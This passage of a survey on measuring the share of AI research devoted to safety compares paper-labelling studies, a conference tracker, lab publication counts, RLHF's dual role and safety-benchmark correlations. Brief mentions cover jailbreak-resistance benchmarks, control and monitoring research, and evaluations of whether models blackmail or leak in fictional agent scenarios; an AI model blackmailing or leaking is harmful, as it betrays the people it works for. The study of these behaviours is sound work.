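Some safety keywords are specific to the field, such as "shutdown problem", but others are common words such as "testing" and "validation". The appendix lists only about 80 terms from each list. None of these terms appears in the invented abstract about a grader that detects tampering, so that paper might never have reached Gemini.

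The prompt defined safety as the technical work of making sure advanced AI systems are "robust, reliable, and behave as intended". Its topics included value alignment, robustness, interpretability and the avoidance of catastrophic risks. It also listed "scalability", which presumably meant scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check), but Gemini could have read it to include work on making models larger.

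This is much broader than the description of safety in the paper's abstract, which mentions scaled intelligence, deceptive behaviour and existential risk. Some of the social distance that Roytburg and Miller measured may therefore be distance between ethics researchers and people who make image classifiers more robust.

### How Roytburg and Miller checked their labels

Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 hand-labelled papers: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS. The safety keywords found 90.67% of the safety papers and the ethics keywords found 80% of the ethics papers. Both figures are probably too high, because the safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys as the keywords.

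The false-positive rates were 41.3% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords, which is why the study added Gemini. These rates are hard to reconcile with the full run. If the ethics keywords alone matched 56% of unrelated NeurIPS papers, more than 8,000 of the conference's 15,407 papers should have passed the search, but only 1,970 did. Perhaps the rates also count safety papers that matched ethics keywords and ethics papers that matched safety keywords.

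To test Gemini, two people reviewed 120 of its decisions, 40 each from ACL 2025, NeurIPS 2024 and ICML 2022. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, which they say represents 111 examples. Since 111 divided by 120 is 0.925, the figure appears to be the raw agreement rate rather than kappa. If each person kept 54% of the papers, as Gemini did overall, the true kappa would be about 0.85, which is still high.

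One of the two people agreed with Gemini on 109 of the decisions, and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller also ran Gemini on the hand-picked examples, apparently the ones from the keyword test, and it got all but one right. These results suggest that Gemini followed the broad definition fairly well, but Roytburg and Miller did not report separately how often it chose correctly between safety and ethics. They left the whole appendix out of the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

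### Where the labels differ

Silva and Oduro matched papers by title, conference and year. They found 4,317 of the 5,446 papers that Roytburg and Miller had kept from conferences in both collections. The unmatched papers probably include workshop and special-track papers, which Silva and Oduro's collection left out.

They report the comparison in percentages. The following table converts these to numbers of papers, so some rows may be off by one or two:

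| Label from Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro: safety | Reliability | General machine learning | Ethics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 514 (27.3%) | 583 (31.0%) | 604 (32.1%) | 181 (9.6%) | 1,882 |
| Explainability | 66 (19.2%) | 153 (44.5%) | 62 (18.0%) | 63 (18.3%) | 344 |
| Ethics | 98 (4.7%) | 94 (4.5%) | 201 (9.6%) | 1,696 (81.1%) | 2,091 |

The explainability papers have their own row, although Roytburg and Miller treated explainability as part of safety. Judging by their description of the earlier method, Silva and Oduro seem to have used Gemini's labels in their comparison, not the keyword scores.

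When both studies placed a paper in either safety or ethics, they usually agreed on which of the two it was. Excluding the explainability row, 2,489 papers meet this condition, and the labels match for 89% of them, with a kappa of 0.71. The studies agreed much less on which of the 4,317 papers were about safety at all. Kappa for that comparison is only about 0.2, whether or not explainability counts as safety. Estimating how much AI research goes into safety depends on separating safety papers from all others.

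The final overlap is probably smaller still. The table uses labels from the first-stage screen, and the second stage then removed 31% of the safety candidates. If that stage removed the same proportion of the 514 papers, about 350 would remain, or 19% of the 1,882.

Agreement also varied by conference. Silva and Oduro placed 96.6% of the matched papers from the ethics conference FAccT in either ethics or safety, compared with 37.3% of those from NeurIPS. Most FAccT papers concern ethics, which both studies define similarly. NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference, publishes far more work on robustness, uncertainty and explanation, where the definitions differ.

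### Robustness and explainability

Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro gave 1,368 a different label. They labelled 583 of these (43%) as reliability, and nearly all of those 583 disagreements are probably due to differences in the definitions. Gemini's prompt listed robustness as a safety topic, while DeepSeek's prompt put the robustness of narrow models in a separate class.

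The number of available labels also matters. Gemini's only options were safety, ethics or neither, so it had to label a robustness paper as safety or discard it, whereas DeepSeek had a class for such papers.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and Wang, 2020), for example, presents a way for an image classifier to recognise inputs unlike those it was trained on, which is described in the abstract as essential for deploying machine learning safely. Roytburg and Miller's method should label the paper safety, because "out-of-distribution" is on the safety keyword list and the aim fits the prompt's definition of reliable systems. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, it belongs in reliability, because it concerns uncertainty in a narrow vision model. These labels are inferred from the written rules, and the models may have assigned different ones.

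Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broad definition of safety can count their reliability class as safety. This raises the overlap from 514 to 1,097 of the 1,882 papers (58%) but leaves 785 unexplained.

### Safety words in another sense

Most of the rest are the 604 papers labelled as general machine learning. Silva and Oduro say that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give conservative reinforcement learning as an example. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn rewards, and "conservative" methods make some of the agent's estimates more cautious. Silva and Oduro do not say how many of the 604 papers fit this explanation.

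*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fits it well. It is about agents that learn from a fixed set of past data, without trying anything new. Such agents tend to overestimate how well an action will turn out, so the method trains them to make estimates no higher than the true value. The paper attributes much of the difficulty to "distributional shift", which is on the safety keyword list. It also mentions that trial and error in the real world can be dangerous, but its aim is to make the agent learn better from the data. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, it belongs in general machine learning. Gemini should also have rejected it, since the prompt included an instruction to look beyond keywords, and a safety label would be an error even under the broad definition.

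*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) has a similar title but gets a different answer. The paper trains an agent to avoid catastrophic failures while still learning. A second model, the critic, makes a cautious estimate of how safe each situation is, and the method puts a mathematical limit on the probability of failure at every step of training. Silva and Oduro would presumably put this in general machine learning too, as conservative reinforcement learning, though their reliability class seems just as suitable.

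But whether this is "another sense" of safety depends on the definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, has a section on safe exploration and calls it arguably the most studied of its problems. Roytburg and Miller took their safety keywords from surveys built around that agenda, so the paper by Bharadhwaj and colleagues is safety research by their standard. Yet the keywords Roytburg and Miller printed don't include "safe exploration" or any other term in the paper's abstract, so the paper could have reached Gemini only through an unprinted keyword.

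The 604 papers therefore probably include some that Gemini should have rejected and others that count as safety only under the broader definition. DeepSeek may also have mislabelled some that meet the narrow definition.

The remaining 181 papers were labelled ethics, and here too the rules overlap. Gemini's prompt used a method that makes language models less likely to produce harmful content as an example of safety research. Silva and Oduro assign most work on social bias in language models to ethics. A method that stops a chatbot from repeating racist stereotypes could therefore be labelled safety under Gemini's prompt and ethics under Silva and Oduro's rules.

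### Papers missing from the comparison

The table contains only papers that Roytburg and Miller kept. If they rejected a paper that Silva and Oduro called safety, it does not appear, so the comparison can't show how often the two studies disagree across all AI research.

Many such papers may exist. Silva and Oduro's screen found 3,172 safety candidates, but only 678 of them are in the table. Some of the others come from conferences or years that Roytburg and Miller did not cover, and some may have titles that did not match. The rest failed either the keyword search or Gemini's review. The published figures do not show how many papers are missing for each reason.

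The studies nevertheless report similar overall percentages. Pure safety papers make up 2.8% of Roytburg and Miller's collection, or 3.4% with the mixed papers included, and confirmed safety papers make up 3.1% of Silva and Oduro's. Although the collections differ, the comparison shows that two close percentages do not necessarily confirm each other, because they can describe largely different sets of papers.

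### How much of the gap is definition

Silva and Oduro attribute the difference on safety to the definitions, and the labels partly support this explanation. Of the 678 papers in the table that Silva and Oduro labelled safety, Roytburg and Miller had put 580 (86%) in safety or explainability, as one would expect if a narrow definition fell mostly within a broad one.

The 604 papers in general machine learning are the uncertain part, and the review of Gemini's decisions gives a rough idea of how many are mistakes. One reviewer disagreed with Gemini on 11 of the 120 papers and the other on 7. If Gemini kept 65 of the 120, in line with its overall rate, and every disagreement was about a paper it should have rejected, then 11% to 17% of the papers it kept were mistakes, or about 200 to 320 of the 1,882 safety papers.

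Even if all of those mistakes were among the 604 papers, about 280 to 400 of those papers would still be safety research under the broad definition. Together with the 583 reliability papers, they make up 63% to 72% of the 1,368 disagreements. The difference in definitions therefore probably accounts for well over half of the disagreements, and Gemini's errors for perhaps a quarter or less. This estimate is rough because it rests on 120 decisions and assumes that DeepSeek applied the narrow definition correctly.

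Someone could get a better estimate with little work by drawing 100 of the 604 papers at random and judging each against both definitions. Roytburg and Miller have published their filtered papers, and Silva and Oduro plan to release their labels. If a paper fails the broad definition, Gemini mislabelled it; if it meets the narrow one, DeepSeek did; and if it meets only the broad one, the disagreement comes from the studies' different definitions. The estimated share of papers in each group would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

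## Two public trackers that use a capabilities category

Few analysts use "capabilities" as a label. Silva and Oduro called their leftover class "general machine learning", and Georgetown's safety classifier only separates safety from everything else. Two public projects from 2026 do have a capabilities category. One labelled the papers accepted at three machine-learning conferences, and the other labelled what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind put on their websites. Neither measures capabilities research well, because the conference project uses the category for any paper that fits nowhere else, and the companies keep much of their capabilities research private.

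### Labelling 55,794 conference papers

The conference tracker is a website where anyone can search the safety papers and see why a model labelled them that way. Its developers had DeepSeek V4 Flash read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model put each paper in one of four classes, which closely resemble Silva and Oduro's:

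- AI safety, covering frontier models and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored it on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to the paper. The developers also wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but left this out because language models judged it poorly and even people sometimes disagreed.

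The model labelled 2,328 papers as safety, or 4.2% of the total:

| Year | Safety's share | Papers labelled safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

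The missing NeurIPS papers probably make little difference to the 2026 share, since the three conferences have had similar shares.

Safety's share grew about 25-fold from 2019 to 2026, but that figure depends on only nine safety papers in 2019. If the model missed another nine that year, the true growth would be about 12-fold. Measuring from 2020 also gives about 12-fold. The share's rise of eight percentage points is much more certain, because a few papers in 2019 hardly affect it.

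False positives could explain the rise only if the false-positive rate had increased greatly. Even if all nine papers labelled as safety in 2019 were mislabelled, the rate that year was 0.33%. At that rate, the model would have produced about 40 false positives in 2026, when it labelled 999 papers as safety. The rate may well have increased, since many more papers now concern language models and mention alignment or harmful output in passing.

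Reviewers' tastes could also affect the trend, because the tracker covers only accepted papers. Overall acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%, but the rate for safety papers is unknown because the developers did not label rejected ones. Reviewers' tastes are unlikely to explain much of the 25-fold growth in safety's share. If the acceptance rate for safety papers had risen from 20% to 30% while the overall rate stayed the same, that alone would have increased the share by half.

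Silva and Oduro's shares for 2023 to 2025 are all within 0.3 percentage points of the tracker's. This is weaker confirmation than it seems because both projects used DeepSeek models and similar classes, and Silva and Oduro's collection includes all three of the tracker's conferences.

The developers published their prompts and the model's reasoning for each paper, so outsiders can inspect any label. They say they revised the prompt to make the classification fair by their own criteria, but they report no test against human labels, so the tracker's precision and recall are unknown. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) show in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* that such a test is feasible for a collection of this size. They used language models to record, among other things, whether 56,800 conference papers shared their code and data. They refined their prompts against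 papers that people had labelled, then checked 160 randomly chosen papers by hand.

### Subdomains and organisations

Interpretability is the largest of the tracker's subdomains, with 28% of the safety papers:

| Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red-teaming | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 |
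| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Agent foundations | 27 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
| Control | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Model organisms | 5 |
| Biological risk | 3 |
| AI welfare | 2 |

The smallest counts are easy to misread because the tracker assigns each paper only one subdomain. For example, a paper might study deception by training a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. That paper might be counted under "scheming and deception" and not under model organisms. Control research, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, overlaps with monitoring in the same way. Many papers on these subjects also appear only at workshops, as preprints or on blogs, which the tracker does not cover.

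The developers also searched the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They verified a link for about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers they could retrieve. The share with a link fell from five of nine safety papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the growth came from researchers with no visible tie to the established safety community. The developers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations.

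The ranking of organisations depends on how the developers credit papers. When they credited each paper only to the organisation that led it, MATS (a training programme for safety researchers) came first with 48 papers and Google DeepMind came third with 42. When they counted every affiliation, Google DeepMind had 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

### What falls into "general capabilities"

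The tracker has no class for "other", so a paper that fits none of the remaining three classes goes into general capabilities. That class would include a proof that every algorithm for a certain learning problem needs at least a million examples, even though the proof improves no AI system and may show that a hoped-for improvement is impossible. It would also include a paper that trains a neural network to estimate the thickness of sea ice from satellite images. Such a paper is capabilities research in a narrow sense, because it makes one tool better at one task, but it does little to make AI systems more capable in general. Both papers would be in the same class as a new method for training the next generation of language models.

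Theory papers alone could be a substantial part of the class. Coakley and colleagues classified 8% of their papers as theoretical, in a collection that included the tracker's three conferences and two others from 2014 to 2024. If the proportion is similar in the tracker, it contains about 4,400 theory papers, almost twice the number of safety papers. Some of the theory papers belong in the safety, reliability or ethics classes, but most probably do not.

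The tracker has 53,466 papers outside its safety class and 2,328 inside it, a ratio of about 23 to 1. The larger group includes the reliability and ethics papers as well as theory and scientific applications, so the ratio does not mean that conferences accept 23 capabilities papers for every safety paper.

Mistakes are also hard to notice in a leftover class. If the model had missed 1,000 safety papers, the safety count would be 30% too low, but the combined count for the other three classes would be only 2% too high.

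A more useful capabilities class would have its own definition, such as research whose main aim is to improve the performance of general-purpose models. Theory, applications and everything else could then go into a separate class. Some cases would still be borderline, but readers would know what the capabilities class was meant to include.

### Titles from three laboratories

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, did include an "other" category. Finke wanted to know whether AI companies' publications match their reputations. By Finke's account, people in the AI safety community generally think that Anthropic does the most to make AI go well, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind about equal behind it. The study covered these publications:

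| Company | Publications | Years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts | 2016–2025 |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts | 2021–2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | From 2023 |

Finke collected the titles and dates, then had Gemini Flash 3 estimate from each title the probability that the topic was safety, capabilities or other. A title is much less informative than an abstract. The invented abstract about a grader that detects tampering could have the title "Catching Language Models That Tamper with Tests" or "Better Coding Assistants from Cleaner Rewards". A model given only the title would probably label the first safety and the second capabilities, although the research is the same. Blog titles can be even less informative, such as "Putting up Bumpers" and "Activation Oracles", two posts by Anthropic's alignment researchers. Gemini might recognise a famous post from its training data, but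 it would have to guess the topic of an obscure or recent one.

Finke did not report checking Gemini's labels against a person's, although there were only 378 titles to read.

### Rounding and the fitted trend

To get a yes-or-no label, Finke rounded Gemini's safety probability to 0 or 1, so a title counted as safety if that probability was at least about one half. With three categories, safety can be the most likely one and still fall below that threshold. For example, a title with probabilities of 0.45 for safety, 0.30 for capabilities and 0.25 for other would be labelled "not safety".

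Ten such titles would add nothing to the safety count, whereas adding up their probabilities would give 4.5 safety publications. The sum would be a better estimate if Gemini's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 45% of the titles it scored at 0.45 were about safety. They may not be, since the GPT models in Georgetown's tests gave crude probabilities.

Rounding also merges capabilities with "other", so the study's main result is the share of publications about safety, and capabilities is again part of the remainder.

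Finke needed a way to estimate a trend from very few publications. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year. If half of the posts in a year concerned safety, a simple 90% confidence interval for that year would extend about 20 percentage points in each direction. Finke therefore fitted a curve to each company's labels. If p(t) is the probability that something published at time t concerns safety, the usual form of this model is:

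log(p(t) / (1 − p(t))) = f(t)

Here f(t) is a series of straight lines joined end to end. The logarithm keeps p(t) between 0 and 1, however steep the lines are. The fitting procedure chooses the lines that make the observed labels most probable, so the estimate for a year with few posts also draws on the years around it. Finke's 90% confidence intervals for each curve allow for chance variation, but not for titles that Gemini mislabelled or posts that Finke did not collect.

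The curves showed safety's share rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind, and falling at Anthropic. Finke called Anthropic's fall the biggest surprise in the data. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023, and that someone looking only at current output might rank it level with OpenAI. However, the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly overlapped. Finke also suggested a harmless explanation for the fall, that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while publishing more about products such as its coding tool, Claude Code.

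Finke recommended the AI Safety Index as a much better version of the comparison. In the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic again has the highest overall grade and leads in five of six areas. The index grades a company's practices, such as risk assessment and governance, not the share of its publications that concern safety, so this result does not contradict Finke's trend.

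### Missing posts and unequal publications

After Finke posted the study on a forum, one reader noted that it seemed to omit Anthropic's separate alignment blog. With help from Claude, the reader listed 15 items that appeared only there, including work on detecting lies and the results of a joint alignment exercise with OpenAI. Finke agreed that a second version should add the blog, and released Gemini's labels so others could check them.

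This omission could produce a downward trend by itself. Suppose Anthropic published 20 posts on safety and 20 on other subjects every year. If ten of the safety posts moved to a separate blog, safety's share of the main site would fall from 50% to 33%, with no change in the research.

Another reader objected that Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models. The company can publish this work freely, which lowers safety's share of its output compared with companies that do little science. Finke had already warned against comparing Google DeepMind too closely with the other two, because an entry in an index of papers is not equivalent to a post on a company's website. OpenAI also seemed to have a higher bar for posting than Anthropic. Finke considered these unequal units the study's biggest fault and thought a better version would use preprints, perhaps weighted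 by the number of authors.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues had already made some of these improvements in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They used OpenAlex and the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic to collect papers on generative AI by authors at five companies and six universities. They searched for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", which excluded most of Google DeepMind's other science, and used OpenAI's o3-mini to help label the papers from their titles and abstracts. For much of the analysis, they divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

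They found 383 papers on safety and reliability among 2,157 from the companies, or 18%. The share may be nearer 15%, because their stated total of 9,439 papers adds up only if the 383 are counted separately from the 2,157. Their definition is broad and includes work on making deployed products more reliable.

### Research that companies do not publish

The most serious objection to Finke's study also applies to the one by Strauss and colleagues. A reader argued that the important question is how much frontier language model research goes into safety, and that companies publish little of that research. Finke asked whether removing unrelated topics would help, and said that outsiders should at least see the successful results after about six months. The reader replied that only private data could answer the question.

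Some evidence supports each position. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to Fortune (2026). An embargo only delays a paper, which fits Finke's expectation. But the newspaper's sources, seven current and former DeepMind scientists, also described stricter vetting, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Vetting can stop a paper from appearing at all. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' public research output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

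Companies keep some safety research private too. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees. One former OpenAI employee wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, while a researcher there said that most of its work on existential risk is published. Two Anthropic researchers described considerable freedom to publish, limited mainly by the effort it takes.

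A published share therefore depends on how much of each kind of research a company releases. Suppose a company completes 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects every year, and that every label is correct:

| Safety projects published | Capabilities projects published | Safety's share of publications |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 72 of 90 | 10% |
| 8 of 10 | 36 of 90 | 18% |
| 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 31% |
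| 4 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 18% |

The true share is 10% in every row. A company that moved from the first row to the third would appear to have tripled its emphasis on safety, although it had only become more secretive about capabilities. The second and fourth rows give the same result, although the company in the fourth row publishes half as much of everything.

The general relationship is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of safety projects divided by the number of capabilities projects. If s is the proportion of safety projects that a company publishes and c is the proportion of capabilities projects, then:

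published odds = true odds × (s / c)

Better labels cannot fix the problem, because even a perfect classifier would give the exact published odds but leave s / c unknown. Analysts can estimate a classifier's errors by asking experts to label a sample of the collection, but no sample of published work includes the projects that companies kept private.

It is plausible that s is larger than c, which would make published shares too high. A company can win customers if its model succeeds at a task where a rival's fails, so it has good reason to keep its methods secret. A serious safety failure, by contrast, might put customers off AI altogether, so every company has a reason to help its rivals avoid one. But a company may still hold back safety methods that make its products more useful or would help it comply with future laws before its competitors can. These incentives could vary between companies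 and change over time, so a single correction would not work in every case.

The same problem affects the conference tracker to a lesser degree, since most safety papers there have no author from a large AI company. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of conference papers with an industry author had declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The decline may partly reflect growing secrecy and partly the rapid growth of academic research. If companies have reduced their submissions of capabilities papers faster than those of safety papers, that explains part of the rise in safety's share that the tracker shows.

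Staff counts don't depend on what gets published. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts safety teams at less than 5% of all staff at one large laboratory and less than 3%, 3%, 2% and 1% at four others. These estimates use only public information, and the staff totals include salespeople, lawyers and other non-research staff, so safety's share of research staff could be considerably higher.

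## Papers that serve both safety and capabilities

Most published estimates of how much AI research is safety research come from studies that put each paper in one class. This works badly for papers that make AI systems both safer and more capable. The best-known example is research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as alignment research and became a standard way to make language models useful.

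### Training from human feedback

In RLHF, people compare two examples of an AI system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to behave in ways this model scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to teach agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The agents needed human feedback on less than 1% of their actions.

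The abstract does not mention safety or alignment. It presents the method as a way to communicate complex goals and reduce the cost of human oversight, which are alignment concerns, but also as a way to solve difficult tasks without a programmed reward. A classifier could reasonably assign either label.

Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to GPT-3 and described this as "aligning language models". The resulting models, called InstructGPT, followed users' instructions more reliably. This is alignment in the sense of doing what the user intends, but it also improves the product. Arb Research lists such training as "iterative alignment" and estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on it "in some sense", mostly in the teams that prepare models for release. Any count of safety staff therefore depends heavily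 on whether it includes these people.

Robustness research is also hard to label because it serves both safety and capabilities. A self-driving car that recognises pedestrians in fog is safer, but poor robustness is also one reason such cars are not in wider use, so fixing it makes the technology more capable.

### Whether an abstract can reveal a paper's effect

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended the earlier work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried basic solutions. He also thought RLHF added little commercial value, because training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well and somebody would have developed RLHF eventually.

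A critic replied in the comments that RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. The two then found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Christiano was willing to accept $10 billion as 2% to 5% of all investment in AI, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion would speed up progress several times as much as other AI spending. They still disagreed about whether OpenAI could have built an equally successful product without RLHF.

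A paper's abstract cannot show how the research will turn out. Its effect on the balance between safety and capabilities depends on who uses the work, what they use it for, and what they would have done otherwise. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes a similar point, calling it a "contingent empirical question" whether alignment work increases the risk of misuse. It recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of how people could misuse their methods. A classifier with access to the full text could use these assessments, but they would only be predictions.

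One reply to this argument is that topic labels still record where effort goes. An analyst who gave the 2017 paper the topic label "learning from human feedback" would not have needed to revise it when ChatGPT appeared. A label based on effect might have changed from safety to capabilities, altering the 2017 figures even though the work done that year was the same. Topic labels are therefore better for counting papers on a subject, but they don't show whether those papers made AI safer on balance. A rising safety share could include a lot of work that mainly improves products.

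### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing*, tested part of this overlap by measuring whether more capable models also score higher on safety benchmarks. They took these steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put each benchmark on the same scale.
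2. They found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for 71% of the variation in scores.
3. They used those weights to calculate one capabilities score for each model. If zᵢⱼ is model i's standardised score on benchmark j and wⱼ is the benchmark's weight, the capabilities score is the sum of wⱼzᵢⱼ over all the benchmarks.
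4. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

A higher score always meant a safer model. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
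|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

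Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. MT-Bench is especially relevant to RLHF because it measures the kind of human preference that RLHF trains models to satisfy. A company could raise its MT-Bench score by building a larger model and describe the result as progress on alignment.

Results for image classifiers show that "robustness" is too broad a label to determine whether a paper serves safety alone or capabilities as well. Scores on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often mislabel, had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to an attack that makes small, calculated changes to an image had a correlation of −0.42. Papers on either subject would usually count as safety under Georgetown's definition, but ordinary improvements in image recognition would probably raise only the ImageNet-A scores.

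These correlations describe benchmarks, not papers. If a new method raises the same model's TruthfulQA score, that may be real safety progress, even though the benchmark tracks capability across models. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) overlooks this difficulty when it proposes a fund that would support only projects whose correlation with capabilities is below a threshold. A benchmark's correlation is calculated from the scores of dozens of models, but a single project usually has no equivalent set of scores.

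Later studies have found that the relationship between safety and capability benchmarks varies a great deal. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks with the same safety label, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative. Ren and colleagues had found that most of their bias benchmarks were only weakly related to capability, but Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model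 can get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, showed that these correlations are unreliable when they come from only a few models. The correlation between a model's general knowledge and how often it correctly recognised harmless records of an AI agent's actions was 0.85 across their first nine models but 0.16 across 20. Models with more general knowledge completed more tasks, but their safety results were mixed. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40.

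*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general ability and their safety. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), however, says that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Both findings can be correct, since they concern different kinds of behaviour and different models.

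### How far safety papers depend on capable models

A 2026 study posted on an online forum examined how much safety research needs advanced models. Leaders of AI companies have argued that they must build more capable systems to make progress on safety, while critics think much of the work can use older models or none at all.

The study's author collected 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of technical safety research, including Arb Research's review for 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each one using the text, the publication date, the models it used and information about the most capable model at the time. The prompt defined four scores:

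| Score | Meaning | Share of scored papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result does not depend on experiments with AI models | 12.4% |
| 2 | Smaller, older or specialised models were enough | 52.0% |
| 3 | More capable models strengthened the work, but weaker ones could show the main result | 32.9% |
| 4 | The main result required a model at the frontier, meaning among the most capable of its time | 2.7% |

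A paper could score 4 only if it contained evidence that a weaker model could not have produced the main result. Using a frontier model was not enough. GPT-5.6 Sol found too little evidence to score 44 papers, leaving 477.

The scores varied widely by subfield. All 43 papers on theory and agent foundations scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability. Evaluations and benchmarks was the only subfield with a median score of 3. Control and monitoring had the largest share of frontier-dependent papers, at 8.9%, probably because safeguards are hard to test against a model too weak to get around them.

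The frontier-dependent share was 6.5% in 2023 and 1.9% in 2025, but this is weak evidence of a decline because the counts are small. Only 13 papers from all years scored 4. About five of them were among the 268 papers from 2025, so at most eight came from 2023. A few different labels could change the trend considerably.

The author tested three versions of the prompt on the same 100 papers. No paper received a rating of 4 under the standard version, but 4 to 5% did under a version with a lower threshold for finding dependence. That difference is about as large as the reported decline. The conclusion that frontier dependence is rare is much better supported, since it held under all three prompts.

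The author calibrated the prompt using some manual labels, but checked only ten papers from a random sample by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same score as the author on five and differed by one point on the other five, usually scoring higher. None of these disagreements involved a score of 4, the category used for the trend, so the check provides almost no evidence about that category. The sample also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, where the author expects frontier dependence to be most common.

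A score for how much a safety paper depends on capabilities doesn't show whether the paper speeds up AI development. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) would probably score 2, because its agents played Atari games and moved simulated robots, yet its method later helped make chatbots commercially successful. A test of whether the newest model can help someone make a biological weapon might score 4 and do nothing to improve the model.

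Safety research can also depend on capabilities staying limited. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that some safety methods work only within a certain range of capabilities, so rapid progress can make them obsolete. The four-point scale cannot record this dependence.

### Three ways to label the same paper

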